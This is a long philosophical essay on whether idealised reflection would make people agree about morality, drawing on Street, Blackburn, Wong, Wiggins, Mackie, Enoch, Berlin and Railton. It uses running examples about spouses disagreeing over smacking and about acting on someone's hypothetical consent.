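A realist also has to explain why Caligula is the one who is mistaken. Street thinks that if moral truth did not depend on anyone's attitudes, expecting our values to match it would be like expecting to win a lottery with a huge number of tickets. A realist can reply that we give every ticket the same chance because we know how the draw works. Nothing similar obliges her to think torture is as likely to be good as bad. This may entitle her to keep her view, but Caligula could defend his confidence in the same way.

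Street does expect reflection to produce agreement on one question, whether realism is true. *Objectivity and Truth* describes an objection that uses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin as its example. Dworkin might judge that torture is wrong, and that it would be wrong even if his considered judgments came to favour it. If this judgment survived his own scrutiny, constructivism would imply that constructivism is false. Street answers that it couldn't survive, because anyone can ask where his values came from, and a person who learns that evolution shaped them will find no good explanation of how they came to match truths independent of human attitudes. This prediction is bold, since evolved minds seem able to know mathematics, and many realists who have studied her argument are still realists.

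### Caligula and human beings

Critics find it repugnant that on Street's view Caligula has a reason to torture people. She replies that no actual human being is likely to meet the conditions for having such a reason, and that Caligula would seem less baffling if we could imagine him in full detail. She adds that his reasons give the rest of us no reason to share his values, and that we would be entitled to condemn and stop him.

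Defenders of the convergence claim can also point out that a human Caligula is unlikely. Even the emperor did not fully match the philosophical version. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, he was so distraught when his sister Drusilla died that he fled the city by night. A man who grieves like that cares about at least one other person, so someone arguing with him would have something to appeal to. Psychopaths may be the nearest human equivalent, but they are often careless of their own future as well as of other people, so they are poor examples of perfect coherence.

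But people can begin from different values without being monsters. Ben, who helps Ann run the care home, gives more weight to harm than she does. If his weights fit everything else he believes, Street's argument implies that examining them would give him no reason to adopt Ann's. He could know every resident by name and feel for all of them, and still want to unlock the doors when Ann would keep them locked.

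Real people's values are seldom this consistent. Ben may find that he gives benefit much more weight when he votes on road safety. He would then have to change one of the two weights, but it could be either, so discovering the inconsistency doesn't guarantee that he will move towards Ann.

### Two arguments in a different order

People who start with identical values may also end up disagreeing. Reflection often means finding that a general principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, and deciding which to keep. That decision can affect how they resolve the next conflict.

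Take two friends, Frances and Leo, who each hold three beliefs with the same degree of confidence, measured out of ten:

- A newborn baby matters as much as an adult (9).
- How much a creature matters depends on how intelligent it is (6).
- A chicken's pain matters as much as the same pain in a person (4).

Neither has noticed that the belief about intelligence conflicts with the other two. Whenever an argument shows them that two of their beliefs conflict, they give up the one they hold less confidently.

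Frances first hears an argument that if intelligence decides how much a creature matters, a pig matters more than a newborn baby, because the pig is more intelligent. She is surer that the baby matters more than she is about intelligence, so she gives up the belief about intelligence. A month later, a colleague tells her that chickens are too stupid for their pain to matter much. His argument relies on the belief she gave up, so she continues to think that their pain matters.

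Leo hears the colleague first. He is surer about intelligence than about chickens, so he gives up his belief about chickens. When he later hears about the pig and the baby, he gives up the belief about intelligence too. Frances and Leo have now heard the same arguments and followed the same rule, but she still thinks a chicken's pain matters as much as a person's, and he doesn't.

A good reply to this example is that Leo gave up his belief about chickens only because of a principle he has since rejected, so he ought to reconsider that belief. If he does, he will probably return to it and agree with Frances. A judge who remembered why he had dropped each of his beliefs could undo many accidents of this kind.

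Leo will find it harder to go back if hearing the first argument changed more than his opinions. Suppose he took a job in a poultry plant because he no longer thought chickens mattered much, and worked there for three years before he heard about the pig and the baby. At first the noise of the birds upset him, but now he hardly notices it. He remembers that he used to care about their pain, but he can no longer find any of that concern in himself.

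Frances would say that the job has hardened Leo. Leo could compare himself to a medical student who stops feeling faint at the sight of blood. Nobody advises the student to get that feeling back. To decide who is right, we need to know whether Leo lost a sensitivity or got over a weakness, and he and Frances will probably disagree about that because they have had different experiences. Many small changes of this kind could leave two people with very different moral views, which is why William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have discussed whether reflection might be a random walk.

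The order of the arguments would not affect a judge who could consider them all at once, before any of his feelings had faded. He could also imagine hearing them in every possible order and distrust any belief that survived in only some of those orders. Human beings, however, hear arguments one at a time. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments can't show how much the order matters in the long run, because spending a few minutes on a questionnaire is very different from spending three years in a poultry plant.

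### Blackburn's branching tree

Simon Blackburn discussed a similar problem in *Spreading the Word* (1984). He thought that moral judgments express attitudes, and he wanted to show that people who accept this can still call some moral judgments true. People can improve their attitudes, for instance by learning more or by better imagining other people's lives. Blackburn suggested that a moral judgment is true if the attitude it expresses belongs to, or follows from, the set of attitudes someone would have after taking every possible opportunity for improvement.

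This definition works only if there is one such set. Blackburn worried that the route to it might branch like a tree. At some point a person might be able to improve her attitudes in either of two ways, and each might lead through further improvements to a different final set. He illustrated this with Hume's example of a young reader who loves Ovid and an older one who prefers Tacitus, a difference Hume thought blameless. If "Ovid is the better writer" belongs to one final set and "Tacitus is the better writer" to the other, the definition doesn't determine which judgment is true.

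Blackburn answered that someone who sees both branches as equally good should change her attitude. If she prefers Ovid but thinks that an equally good judge could prefer Tacitus, she no longer has grounds to insist that Ovid is better. She might conclude that they are equally good, or that it is a mistake to rank them at all. The same applies to the judge who prefers Tacitus. So neither had finished improving, and the next improvement would bring them to agree.

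This answer seems right about favourite authors, but it is less satisfactory when one person thinks an act wrong and the other thinks it permissible. If Frances and Leo both decided that their views about chickens were equally good, they would need a judgment between the two. It couldn't be that people may treat chickens either way, because Leo already thinks that. They could both become unsure whether Leo's way of treating chickens is wrong, but they might still disagree about how careful this uncertainty should make them.

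Blackburn's answer also applies only to people who think both branches are equally good. Frances thinks her branch is better because Leo reached his by growing used to suffering, while Leo thinks his is better because he knows far more about chickens than she does. Neither has any reason to revise their view unless something weakens their confidence in it. The ideally coherent Caligula would also rate his own values above ours.

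This would not have troubled Blackburn much, because he thought we always have to judge other people's attitudes from within our own. Davis quotes Blackburn's later remark that the issue with the relativist is "fundamentally one of self-confidence". Davis also counts Blackburn among the philosophers who reject relativism but leave room for radical disagreement, because he allows that there may be more than one best possible set of attitudes. Blackburn's answer to branching is easiest to accept as advice to someone who can see both branches, and it doesn't predict that Frances and Leo will ever see them the same way.

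### Several adequate moralities

Blackburn's readers were choosing between two authors, but David Wong thinks people can face a similar choice between whole moralities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls his view pluralistic relativism and holds that more than one morality can be true, although facts about human beings rule out a great many.

He reaches these limits by asking what morality is for. He thinks it has to help people cooperate and help individuals flourish. Since most people are somewhat selfish, they will not keep cooperating unless they can expect some good in return, so every adequate morality must include a norm of reciprocity. People also need a sense of who they are and the ability to act effectively, which they can develop only in close relationships such as family ties. A morality that required everyone to be impartial all the time would therefore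 fail.

Two different moralities could meet these demands. In one country, a grown daughter moves back home when her father can no longer live alone, and her neighbours would be shocked if she didn't. In another, people pay high taxes for good nursing homes and would think a father selfish if he asked his daughter to give up her work. Both countries look after the old and return good for good, the second partly through taxes. People in both value loyalty to parents and the freedom to shape their own lives, but rank them differently. A third country, where nobody did anything for old people who could no longer work, would fail Wong's test because it would give nothing back to people who had spent their lives supporting others.

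David Copp thinks that human needs leave less room for disagreement. He argues that the right moral code for a society is the one it would be rationally required to choose, and that this depends mainly on needs that all societies share. He expects justified codes to be quite similar, since each must provide for needs such as survival, self-respect and friendship. But the codes in the first two countries might meet all of these needs about equally well. Even on Copp's theory, the choice between them would then depend on what else each society values.

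A moral objectivist, who thinks that moral judgments are true or false for everyone, can reply that a fuller understanding of human nature would settle the choice. If fathers in nursing homes turned out to be desperately lonely, or if daughters who moved home came to hate their fathers, people in the country that favors that arrangement would have reason to reconsider. This hope is reasonable, and researchers could look for the evidence. But they might find some loneliness in one country and some resentment in the other, and people would still have to decide which was worse.

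The objectivist may instead say that both arrangements are permissible, and that this is true for everyone. Enlightened judges could then agree about the two countries without choosing between them. Their agreement would work well enough for people who stayed in the country where they were born. It would be less help to a daughter who grew up in the first country and moved to the second, and whose father now needs help at home. She might accept that both moralities are adequate, but she would still have to decide whether to go back, and her brother might think she had decided wrongly.

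People who share a morality can also disagree about what it requires. Everyone in the first country agrees that a daughter must look after her father, but her neighbours may disagree about whether this includes moving home when he is merely lonely. Davis points out that a relativist could try to explain this by saying that each neighbour uses further standards to interpret the shared ones. But those further standards may be just as open to interpretation, so the relativist would need another set, and so on without end. He concludes that even a relativist should admit that people can disagree radically within a single moral outlook.

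Wong thinks his view best explains a common experience he calls moral ambivalence. A person disagrees with someone about a moral question but finds the other view so reasonable that she becomes less sure that hers is the only right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some experiments that fit this idea. Participants read about two people who disagreed on a moral question, then said whether both could be right. They were more likely to insist that only one could be right when the two people came from the same culture. But participants may have assumed that people in a distant culture face different circumstances, in which case their answers would have little to do with ambivalence. Moral ambivalence could also have a simpler explanation, since people often lose confidence in a view when a sensible person rejects it, even if the question has a single right answer.

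### Possible judges and human judges

Caligula doesn't count against a convergence claim that is only about human beings. Parfit's Convergence Claim, for example, covers nearly all of us, so a being unlike any of us doesn't refute it. But one coherent torturer would refute Smith's claim, even if no such person ever lived.

The smaller difference between Ann and Ben is more of a problem for Parfit. If many ordinary people differ as they do, and no amount of reflection changes their weights, they will keep disagreeing about close cases. How much this matters depends on how many of the questions people care about are close and how far apart people's weights are, and nobody knows either of these things.

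The order of arguments also matters mainly for human beings, who forget, get used to things and can't take in everything at once. A judge without these limits could go back to the beliefs that Frances and Leo shared at the start and consider both arguments together. That would give them a single answer, but not Ann and Ben, who started with different weights.

Wong's argument starts from human needs, so it applies directly to human beings. If the needs people share are not enough to determine a single morality, adding judges with other needs is unlikely to make agreement easier. But on his view, people everywhere could still agree to condemn both a country that abandoned its old people and any morality that gave Caligula what he wanted.

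Ruth and Colin live in the same country and both love their daughter, so they may disagree about smacking partly because of the order in which they learned things. Colin's parents smacked him, rarely and calmly, long before he heard anyone argue that it was wrong. Ruth had heard all the arguments years before their daughter ran into the road.

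## What the presumption of agreement can support

Nobody knows whether Ruth and Colin would agree about smacking if each could take in everything the other has learned. They can still assume that they would until they find evidence against it. This working assumption of convergence is the presumption of agreement. It may be sensible for two people who have to bring up a child together, but people often infer more from it than it supports. Ruth, for example, may conclude that there is a truth about smacking for them both to find, that it is roughly what she already believes, and that she may act as if Colin had accepted her view.

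### From agreement to truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Wiggins's principle connecting truth and agreement: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." In *Prawda i prawdziwość sądów moralnych*, the Polish version of an essay on truth in morals, Wiggins (1990) lists this among five marks of truth, or features that every true statement must have. Another mark is that a statement's truth doesn't depend on whether anybody believes it, so he wasn't claiming that agreement makes things true.

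Wiggins starts with the experience of holding a belief that nobody else can be persuaded to share. Suppose a woman is sure she can smell gas in her kitchen, but none of her visitors can. If there is gas, they should smell it too, unless something explains why they don't, such as that they all have colds. Without such an explanation, she can't easily dismiss the thought that there is no gas. The better the conditions for noticing something, the stranger it is when people fail to agree about it. He allows that some truths may be out of everyone's reach because good conditions for discovering them never occur.

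The principle allows an inference from truth to agreement. Ruth can't simply reverse it, just as she can't conclude from a wet street that it has rained, since someone may have washed the street. Wiggins therefore adds that agreement supports a belief, in the way he has in mind, only if the best explanation of the agreement requires the belief to be true. He contrasts such agreement with a chorus in which each new singer takes up a note only because the others are singing it.

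His model is the agreement that 7 + 5 = 12. A full explanation of this agreement would show that any other answer leads to a contradiction, so people believe it because there is nothing else to think. The explanation doesn't require numbers to act on people's brains, which makes arithmetic a more promising model for morals than eyesight. Someone who gives this explanation also can't consistently deny that 7 + 5 is 12. By contrast, Schroeder could explain why people once agreed that they owed less to distant strangers and still deny that they owed less.

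Wiggins considers whether Kant's test, which asks if one can will a principle as a law for everyone, could supply moral conclusions as firm as those of arithmetic. If exactly one principle passed in each situation, rational people could reach no other conclusion. But Wiggins sees no guarantee that several principles, some of them in conflict, wouldn't all pass. For example, Colin can will that all parents smack a child who keeps running into the road, while Ruth can will that none do. Local custom might then explain why people tested one principle and not another.

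In a passage from *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that Hassan quotes, Bernard Williams accepted that human beings might one day agree about ethics. He thought that the best explanation of agreement in science can be that the agreed answer represents how things are, but that it would be a mistake to explain even complete agreement in ethics this way.

Hassan remarks that this is so far a thesis, not an argument. Gilbert Harman offered one reason for accepting it, using an example that Wiggins discusses. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone past, and the best explanation of his belief includes a proton. A passer-by sees hooligans pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and she immediately thinks that this is wrong. But Harman held that her upbringing explains her reaction, whether or not the act was wrong.

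Wiggins finds this hard to resist, though he notes that appealing to what people have been taught raises the question of why parents teach children to hate this kind of cruelty. If the answer is that anyone who understood what the cat was going through would hate it, the passer-by's upbringing may have taught her to see something that was there. But Brandt's Hopi informants knew that a bird on a string could feel pain, and at least one said that nobody objected.

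Williams compared ethics with physics, while Wiggins compared it with arithmetic. If Wiggins's comparison is better, agreement can point to moral truth even if nothing in ethics causes that agreement the way protons help cause agreement in physics. But then there must be moral questions on which there is only one thing to think. Whether it is wrong to burn a cat for amusement may be one. Contested questions are much less likely examples, because thoughtful people disagree about them. To claim that there is only one thing to think about smacking, Ruth would first have to show that nobody who saw the whole case could think as Colin does, and they disagree about exactly that.

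*Truth, Marks of Truth, and Conditionals* (2022) casts doubt on whether convergence is a mark of truth. It proposes that a claim can be true or false only if different speakers can give it the same sense and know that they are doing so. Ruth and Colin might meet this requirement by making sure they mean the same thing by "cruel". A claim they then disagreed about for the rest of their lives could still be true.

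### Agreement with other causes

In 2016 the philosopher Michael Huemer argued that history contains agreement of the right kind. Over the centuries, people in many countries have turned against slavery, torture and colonial rule, and come to favour democracy and votes for women. Huemer thinks the simplest explanation is that these liberal values are correct and that people have gradually overcome the biases that hid this from them. He argues that anyone who denies this has to explain a very broad trend as a series of coincidences.

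Hassan grants the trend for the sake of argument but doubts that only moral truth could explain it. Shaun Nichols has argued that norms survive better when they fit people's emotions. Nietzsche thought the weak came to value equality because it protected them from the strong, and since most people benefit from that protection, equality could keep spreading to new areas of life. Either process could push many societies in the same direction without anyone discovering a moral truth.

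Hassan says that the possibility of such explanations is enough to undermine Huemer's argument. This seems too quick, because a possible explanation may be much less likely than the one it competes with. A more serious weakness in Huemer's argument is that the countries didn't change their minds separately. In the nineteenth century Britain used treaties and its navy to press other countries to give up the slave trade. Countries that gave it up under this pressure don't each provide independent evidence that it was wrong.

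Huemer also argues that if disagreement would be evidence against moral realism, agreement must be evidence for it. Hassan rejects this symmetry. By the ordinary rules of probability, Huemer is right that agreement would then support realism, but the two kinds of evidence can differ greatly in strength. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some moral question has an answer people can discover. If it does, she puts the chance that they will eventually agree at 90 per cent. If it doesn't, she still puts it at 60 per cent, because people copy their neighbours and share many inherited feelings. Agreement should then raise her confidence that the question has a discoverable answer from 50 to 60 per cent, while disagreement should lower it to 20 per cent.

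If people do agree, the probability that there is a discoverable answer becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

If they go on disagreeing, it becomes

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

Agreement might raise someone's estimate that a moral judgment is true from 50 to 60 per cent, while lasting disagreement might lower it to 20. These figures are invented, but they show how agreement can be weak evidence of truth when other causes could easily have produced it.

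### Why disagreement doesn't refute realism

In *Ethics* (1977), John Mackie made the best-known case that moral disagreement counts against moral truth. He thought that differences between moral codes are more easily explained by different ways of life than by distorted perceptions of objective values. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He thought scientific disagreement, by contrast, arises because people draw speculative conclusions from inadequate evidence.

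The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mackie's explanation doesn't conflict with moral realism. Even if people approve of monogamy because they practise it, monogamy may still be better or worse than the alternatives. The explanation implies only that we can account for the variety of moral codes without mentioning moral truths, not that there are none. But if ways of life also explained the agreement that realists such as Huemer cite, realists would lose one of their reasons for believing in moral truths.

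A realist could accept all of this and say that moral truths exist but people's opinions don't reflect them. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, regards this as a last resort, since truths that nobody can find are little comfort to a realist. He prefers to explain disagreement by pointing out that moral questions can be complicated, that people reason badly, and that many can't or won't imagine being in somebody else's position.

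Enoch puts most weight on self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give nearly all their money to famine relief. Even if they are right, it isn't surprising that almost everyone disagrees, because anyone who agreed would have to give up most of what he owned or regard himself as a moral monster. Mathematicians seldom have so much to lose by accepting a theorem, so self-interest would also explain why people disagree more about morals than about mathematics. Enoch adds that it would have been surprising if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it.

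He thinks the same explanation covers Mackie's example. A man married for thirty years has a strong interest in not discovering that he should have lived differently, so his opinions will tend to match his way of life even if there is a truth about how he should live.

Self-interest explains some moral disagreements much less well. American pollsters regularly find that men and women differ much less over abortion than religious and non-religious people do, although an unwanted pregnancy affects women far more directly. Few people with firm opinions about capital punishment expect to be executed or murdered. Ruth and Colin have the same interest in their daughter's safety. Enoch admits his explanations are only sketches, and he doesn't believe correcting people's factual mistakes would remove all their moral disagreements.

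But a realist doesn't need to explain every disagreement to weaken the argument. In the calculation above, lasting disagreement lowered the probability of a discoverable answer to 20 per cent because the woman had thought such disagreement very unlikely if there was an answer to discover. If self-interest and poor imagination are as common as Enoch thinks, she might put the chance of lasting disagreement at 50 per cent if there is such an answer and 70 per cent if there isn't. Disagreement would then lower her estimate only from 50 to about 42 per cent. Mackie's defenders would need to show that people still disagree when these influences are absent or very weak, and the studies of students and philosophers don't come close to meeting those conditions.

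Enoch sees no reason for realists to say that anyone who understands a moral truth must accept it. The ancient Greeks could have understood what "slavery is wrong" meant and still wrongly denied it. If realists did have to say that understanding guarantees acceptance, disagreement could refute realism outright.

### If Colin could see more, so could Ruth

When Ruth tells Colin that he hasn't yet seen everything, he can say the same to her. The unexhausted-capacity claim applies to everyone, so it gives her no special reason to trust her own view. She also can't infer from the presumption of agreement which view they would come to share. It might be the one she holds now, his, or one that neither has considered.

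Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that disagreement should shake people's confidence in many of their moral beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, her argument is roughly this:

1. A person doesn't know something if someone else denies it and she has no more reason to think that he is mistaken than that she is.
2. On many controversial moral questions, such as capital punishment and eating meat, people are in this position.
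3. So they don't know the answers they give to these questions.

The argument applies to Ruth and Colin as long as neither is better placed than the other. They don't need to be ideal judges, and could be equally ignorant and equally tired.

The argument works only where opinion is fairly evenly divided. McGrath doesn't think that one eccentric can deprive everyone else of knowledge, because the fact that hardly anyone agrees with him is a reason not to treat him as an equal. The philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers surveyed were almost evenly split over one of her two examples, eating meat, but a large majority thought the other, capital punishment, impermissible.

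It is also hard to decide who counts as an equal. Two weather forecasters can compare how often each has been right about rain. Adam Elga pointed out in 2007 that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so they have no agreed record of past successes to compare. If Ruth thinks Colin has been wrong about discipline, honour and what children owe their parents, she won't regard him as equally reliable about smacking. But then she is judging his reliability by how often he agrees with her, the habit Westermarck complained about.

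Even when two people regard each other as equals, the argument shows at most that they lack knowledge now. The philosopher Richard Feldman calls this scepticism contingent, because it leaves open whether anyone could find the answer later. Such scepticism is therefore compatible with the presumption of agreement, and may even give people a reason to keep looking.

Some philosophers think that equals who disagree should also become less confident. Suppose that Ruth is 90 per cent sure that smacking is wrong, that Colin thinks the probability is only 20 per cent, and that each gives the other's opinion as much weight as their own. Both would arrive at 55 per cent. They would now agree on the probability, though neither had learned anything more about smacking or children. Agreement reached this way can't support the claim that insight leads people to agree, because they would have agreed however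 little insight they had.

Another worry applies even if Ruth needn't treat Colin as an equal. If she had grown up in his house, with the same intelligence and the same habit of trusting her feelings, she might well have thought that smacking was harmless. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if her method couldn't easily have led her to a false belief. On that view, Ruth may not know that smacking is wrong even if it is. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what her method is. If she simply trusts the feelings her upbringing gave her, she could easily have gone wrong, but if she also checks them against research and what children say, her upbringing may have mattered less.

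William Tolhurst went further in 1987 and argued that a merely possible opponent could leave a moral belief unjustified. He thought that, for any moral belief, someone could share all the believer's factual beliefs and reason just as well, yet reject the belief. The ideally coherent Caligula would therefore threaten the belief that torture is wrong. Tolhurst saw that a realist could reply that some people have a special ability to recognise moral truths. But the realist would then have to explain what this ability is, and Tolhurst did not claim to have settled whether anyone could do so.

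None of these arguments gives Ruth a reason to adopt Colin's view. If neither of them knows who is right, they still have to decide what to do the next time their daughter runs into the road. Ruth might reasonably give more weight to the risk of doing wrong by hitting a child than to the risk of being too lenient, though Colin would say that being too lenient could get the child killed.

### Arguing, explaining and listening

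Even if it is arrogant of Ruth to announce that she is right and Colin is wrong, it doesn't follow that neither of them is right. Enoch suspects that many people reject moral truth because they dislike this kind of arrogance. But a reason not to say something in an argument is different from a reason to think it false, so Ruth could stop announcing her belief without giving it up.

The presumption of agreement does give her a reason to explain it. If Colin is capable of seeing what she sees, it is worth telling him what she remembers about being small and frightened, and not just sending him another article. In his National Academies essay, Thomas Nagel discusses the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" A person can ask it to appeal to someone's self-interest, or to help them recognise that what happens to another person matters in itself. She would have little reason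 to ask Colin the question in the second way without some hope that he could recognise this.

The presumption also applies to Ruth, so she has the same reason to listen. Colin may be able to describe something about his parents' house that she has never understood. If she is sure how the conversation must end, she will listen only for the point at which he goes wrong. But the presumption can fail. If they have talked honestly for ten years and understand each other's reasons well, Ruth may sensibly stop expecting agreement and look for a rule they can both live with.

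### Acting as if someone had agreed

Suppose Ruth reads Singer on famine relief and is convinced. Colin has saved £3,000 for a motorbike. Ruth knows the password to his savings account and sends the money to a charity that protects children from malaria. When he finds out, she tells him that he would have agreed if he had really thought about it.

She may be right that a year of reading and a visit to a malaria ward would have led Colin to give the money away himself. That would have been a good reason to lend him the book, but he hadn't read it or visited the ward, and he hadn't given her the money.

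In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", Isaiah Berlin warned against reasoning like Ruth's. He distinguished between being free from other people's interference and being one's own master. A smoker who wants to quit may feel that his craving rules him, and that his real self is the part that wants to stop. Berlin thought this way of speaking becomes dangerous when other people claim to know what a person's real self wants and force the person to do it.

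Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to force people to serve an end, such as justice or public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objected to the further claim that they are not being forced, because their real selves have chosen it. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what a man would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

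If Ruth had said the children needed the money more than Colin needed a motorbike, she would have admitted she took it without his permission. He could have answered that it wasn't hers to give, or that she could have sold her own car. When she says the real Colin gave it, she leaves him no way to object. If he is angry, she can take his anger as a sign that he still hasn't thought about it properly.

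She has also stopped treating the presumption of agreement as something evidence could defeat. If Colin read the book carefully, talked it over with her and still wanted the motorbike, this would be some evidence that more reflection wouldn't change his mind. It wouldn't be conclusive, since he has an interest in keeping his money. But if she counts every refusal as proof that he needs to reflect more, no evidence could show her that she was wrong about him.

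Berlin was mainly worried about governments, which can do much more to a person than take his savings. A government may be justified in taxing Colin to pay for malaria nets. Its ministers should say that the children's need justifies making him pay, so that he can dispute this and vote against them. If they instead say that he pays willingly because an enlightened citizen would, they are treating his objections the way Ruth did.

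Nagel's National Academies essay adds that some moral beliefs may properly guide a person's own conduct but are not suitable grounds for official action, which is taken in the name of a public with widely differing convictions. Ruth may give away her own savings because she is certain that Singer is right, but a minister who wants to take everyone's savings needs reasons that don't depend on everyone sharing that certainty.

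### When hypothetical consent carries weight

Some political philosophers appeal to agreements that nobody has made. They ask what rules people would accept if they were choosing as equals, and treat that acceptance as a reason to think the rules fair. Nagel explains that they make the agreement hypothetical so that differences in power and in the ability to make threats don't affect its terms. In a real negotiation, for example, a starving man might accept almost any wage.

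Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Even if Ruth would have sold her car for £2,000 on Monday had anyone asked, a buyer can't insist on that price on Friday. Asking what people would agree to as equals is still useful. If they would reject a rule because it sacrifices some of them to the comfort of the rest, that points to a good reason against the rule. The reason can count even though nobody took part in the choice, but the imagined choice doesn't itself put anyone under an obligation.

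Hypothetical consent can justify a decision more directly when a person can't be asked. Suppose Colin is in hospital under anaesthetic when his old dog swallows a bone. The vet wants £3,000 and needs an answer within the hour. Ruth pays from Colin's savings, because he has spent as much on the dog before and hardly sleeps when it is ill. "He would have agreed" is a fairly good justification here. The dog would die if Ruth waited for him to wake, and she is going by what he already cares about rather than what he might care about after a year of reading.

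In a 2017 article on hypothetical consent, Enoch distinguished between having the last word about one's life and living by one's deep commitments. He argued that hypothetical consent can sometimes matter because living by those commitments matters. When Ruth pays the vet, Colin is unconscious and can't have the last word, but she can still act in keeping with his love for the dog. When she gives his savings to the charity, he is in the next room and could have the last word.

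The same distinction explains why her guess about what he would want counts for much less if he has already answered. If Colin had told her before the operation not to spend any more on the dog, she couldn't set his instruction aside on the grounds that a better-informed Colin would have been more generous. She might have reason to doubt that it still applied if he had given it years earlier or had been thinking of a different illness, but then she would be trying to work out what he meant, not replacing his instruction with a better one.

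When Colin wakes, he may tell Ruth that the dog was fourteen and that he had already decided to let it go the next time it was ill. She would then have to accept that she had been wrong about what he wanted. She has not accepted that she is wrong about what he wants in the case of the motorbike, though he has told her several times.

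## What a person would value if better informed

Colin could be wrong about the motorbike even if Ruth is wrong about him. If he would ride it twice, find that it hurt his back and leave it in the shed, getting what he wants would do him little good. Many philosophers explain mistakes like this by asking what a person would want for himself if he were fully informed. Their theories use idealisation but don't depend on the convergence claim, because a fully informed Ruth may want something quite different for herself.

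### An advisor for each person

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives an exact version of this idea. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Take an actual person, A, and give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. Make sure that he also never errs about how to achieve his aims. He is now A+.
2. Ask A+ what he would want A to want if he had to take A's place, with A's actual condition and circumstances.
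3. Find the facts about A and his circumstances that lead A+ to his answer. These facts give A an "objective interest" in what A+ recommends.
4. Something is non-morally good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this, and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids and how much better he would feel after drinking them. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids, so on Railton's view they are good for Lonnie.

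On this account, Lonnie's dehydration and the rest of his condition make the liquids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus only recognises that they are. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and gives a certain rate of decay a probability of one in five. The laws of physics make that figure right, whatever the physicist thinks.

Firth's ideal observer judges everyone's conduct, and his definition needs all such observers to react alike. Colin-Plus and Ruth-Plus can want opposite things without creating a problem for Railton's definition, because what is good for Colin is a separate question from what is good for Ruth. Firth also removed his observer's attachments to particular people, whereas Colin-Plus starts from Colin's tastes, his bad back and his love for his daughter. Railton expects people with similar constitutions and circumstances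 to have similar interests. Nearly everyone who is dehydrated should drink, for example, but his definition would still hold if some unusual person shouldn't.

A fully informed person may also want things that do him no good. If Colin-Plus could vividly imagine a malaria ward, he might want Colin to give his savings away. It would be odd to conclude that giving away £3,000 is good for Colin, however admirable it may be. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that defenders of these theories usually exclude some informed desires to leave room for self-sacrifice, but have found it hard to say which.

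In *Dispositional theories of value*, written for a 1989 symposium, David Lewis (1999) proposes that something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions. He says this leaves open what valuing is, which kinds of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the two sides of the definition necessarily go together. Lewis took valuing something to be wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes desires them without valuing them. He considered conditions ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible.

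How far this differs from a shared ideal observer depends on who "we" are. If "we" means all human beings, something is a value only if everybody would be disposed to value it, so the definition requires convergence. If it means the speaker and people like him, different groups can have different values. On either reading, the judges are real people who have imagined something well, and they don't have to be impartial. Michael Smith's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), written for the same symposium, defines rightness by desires that all rational creatures would share. Lewis thought it didn't help to call the disposition to value genuine values a part of rationality. He admitted that his own theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed.

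### Whether one person could compare every life

An advisor can recommend one life over another only if he can compare them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable, largely because he couldn't see how anyone could make that comparison. Reading a description of a life doesn't tell the advisor what it is like to lead it. He could instead sample the lives one after another. But a girl who has never heard of anywhere outside her remote village might be content to stay there, and an advisor who has already sampled city life can't feel that contentment, because it depends on not knowing about cities.

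Perhaps someone comparing the lives he could lead should forget each one before he samples the next, and get all his memories back at the end. But the person who then remembers everything isn't any of the people who led those lives, and each of them may have ranked the lives differently.

Connie Rosati developed a similar objection in a 1995 article, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone who chooses between a life of attending kindly to others and one of stubbornly ignoring their feelings is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. Rosati thought an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no character of his own on which to base a preference.

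Norlin doubts that she shows such an advisor to be impossible rather than very hard to imagine. People do compare lives they have led one after the other. Sobel traces the theories he criticises to John Stuart Mill, who relied on judges who knew both of the things they were comparing. A man who has been sober for ten years can compare his evenings at home with his evenings in the pub, and most of us would trust him. But he remembers the pub as a sober man, and his old friends there might say he has forgotten what was good about it.

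An advisor theorist can reply that the ranking doesn't have to be complete. Railton accepts that A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several lives are equally best for A. A theory could also allow that some lives can't be compared. It could say that a life of constant pain would be worse for the village girl than either staying or leaving, but that staying and leaving can't be compared with each other.

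Railton also suggests a way to do without the imaginary advisor. People who want very different things, for example in their careers, usually have different beliefs, and those whose beliefs become more alike tend to want more similar things. If psychologists had a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, they could apply it to the facts about A and work out what full information would do to his desires, without anyone having to live a thousand lives. But no such theory exists, and it would give a single answer only if the order in which a person learned things made no difference in the end, which Railton calls "a big 'if'".

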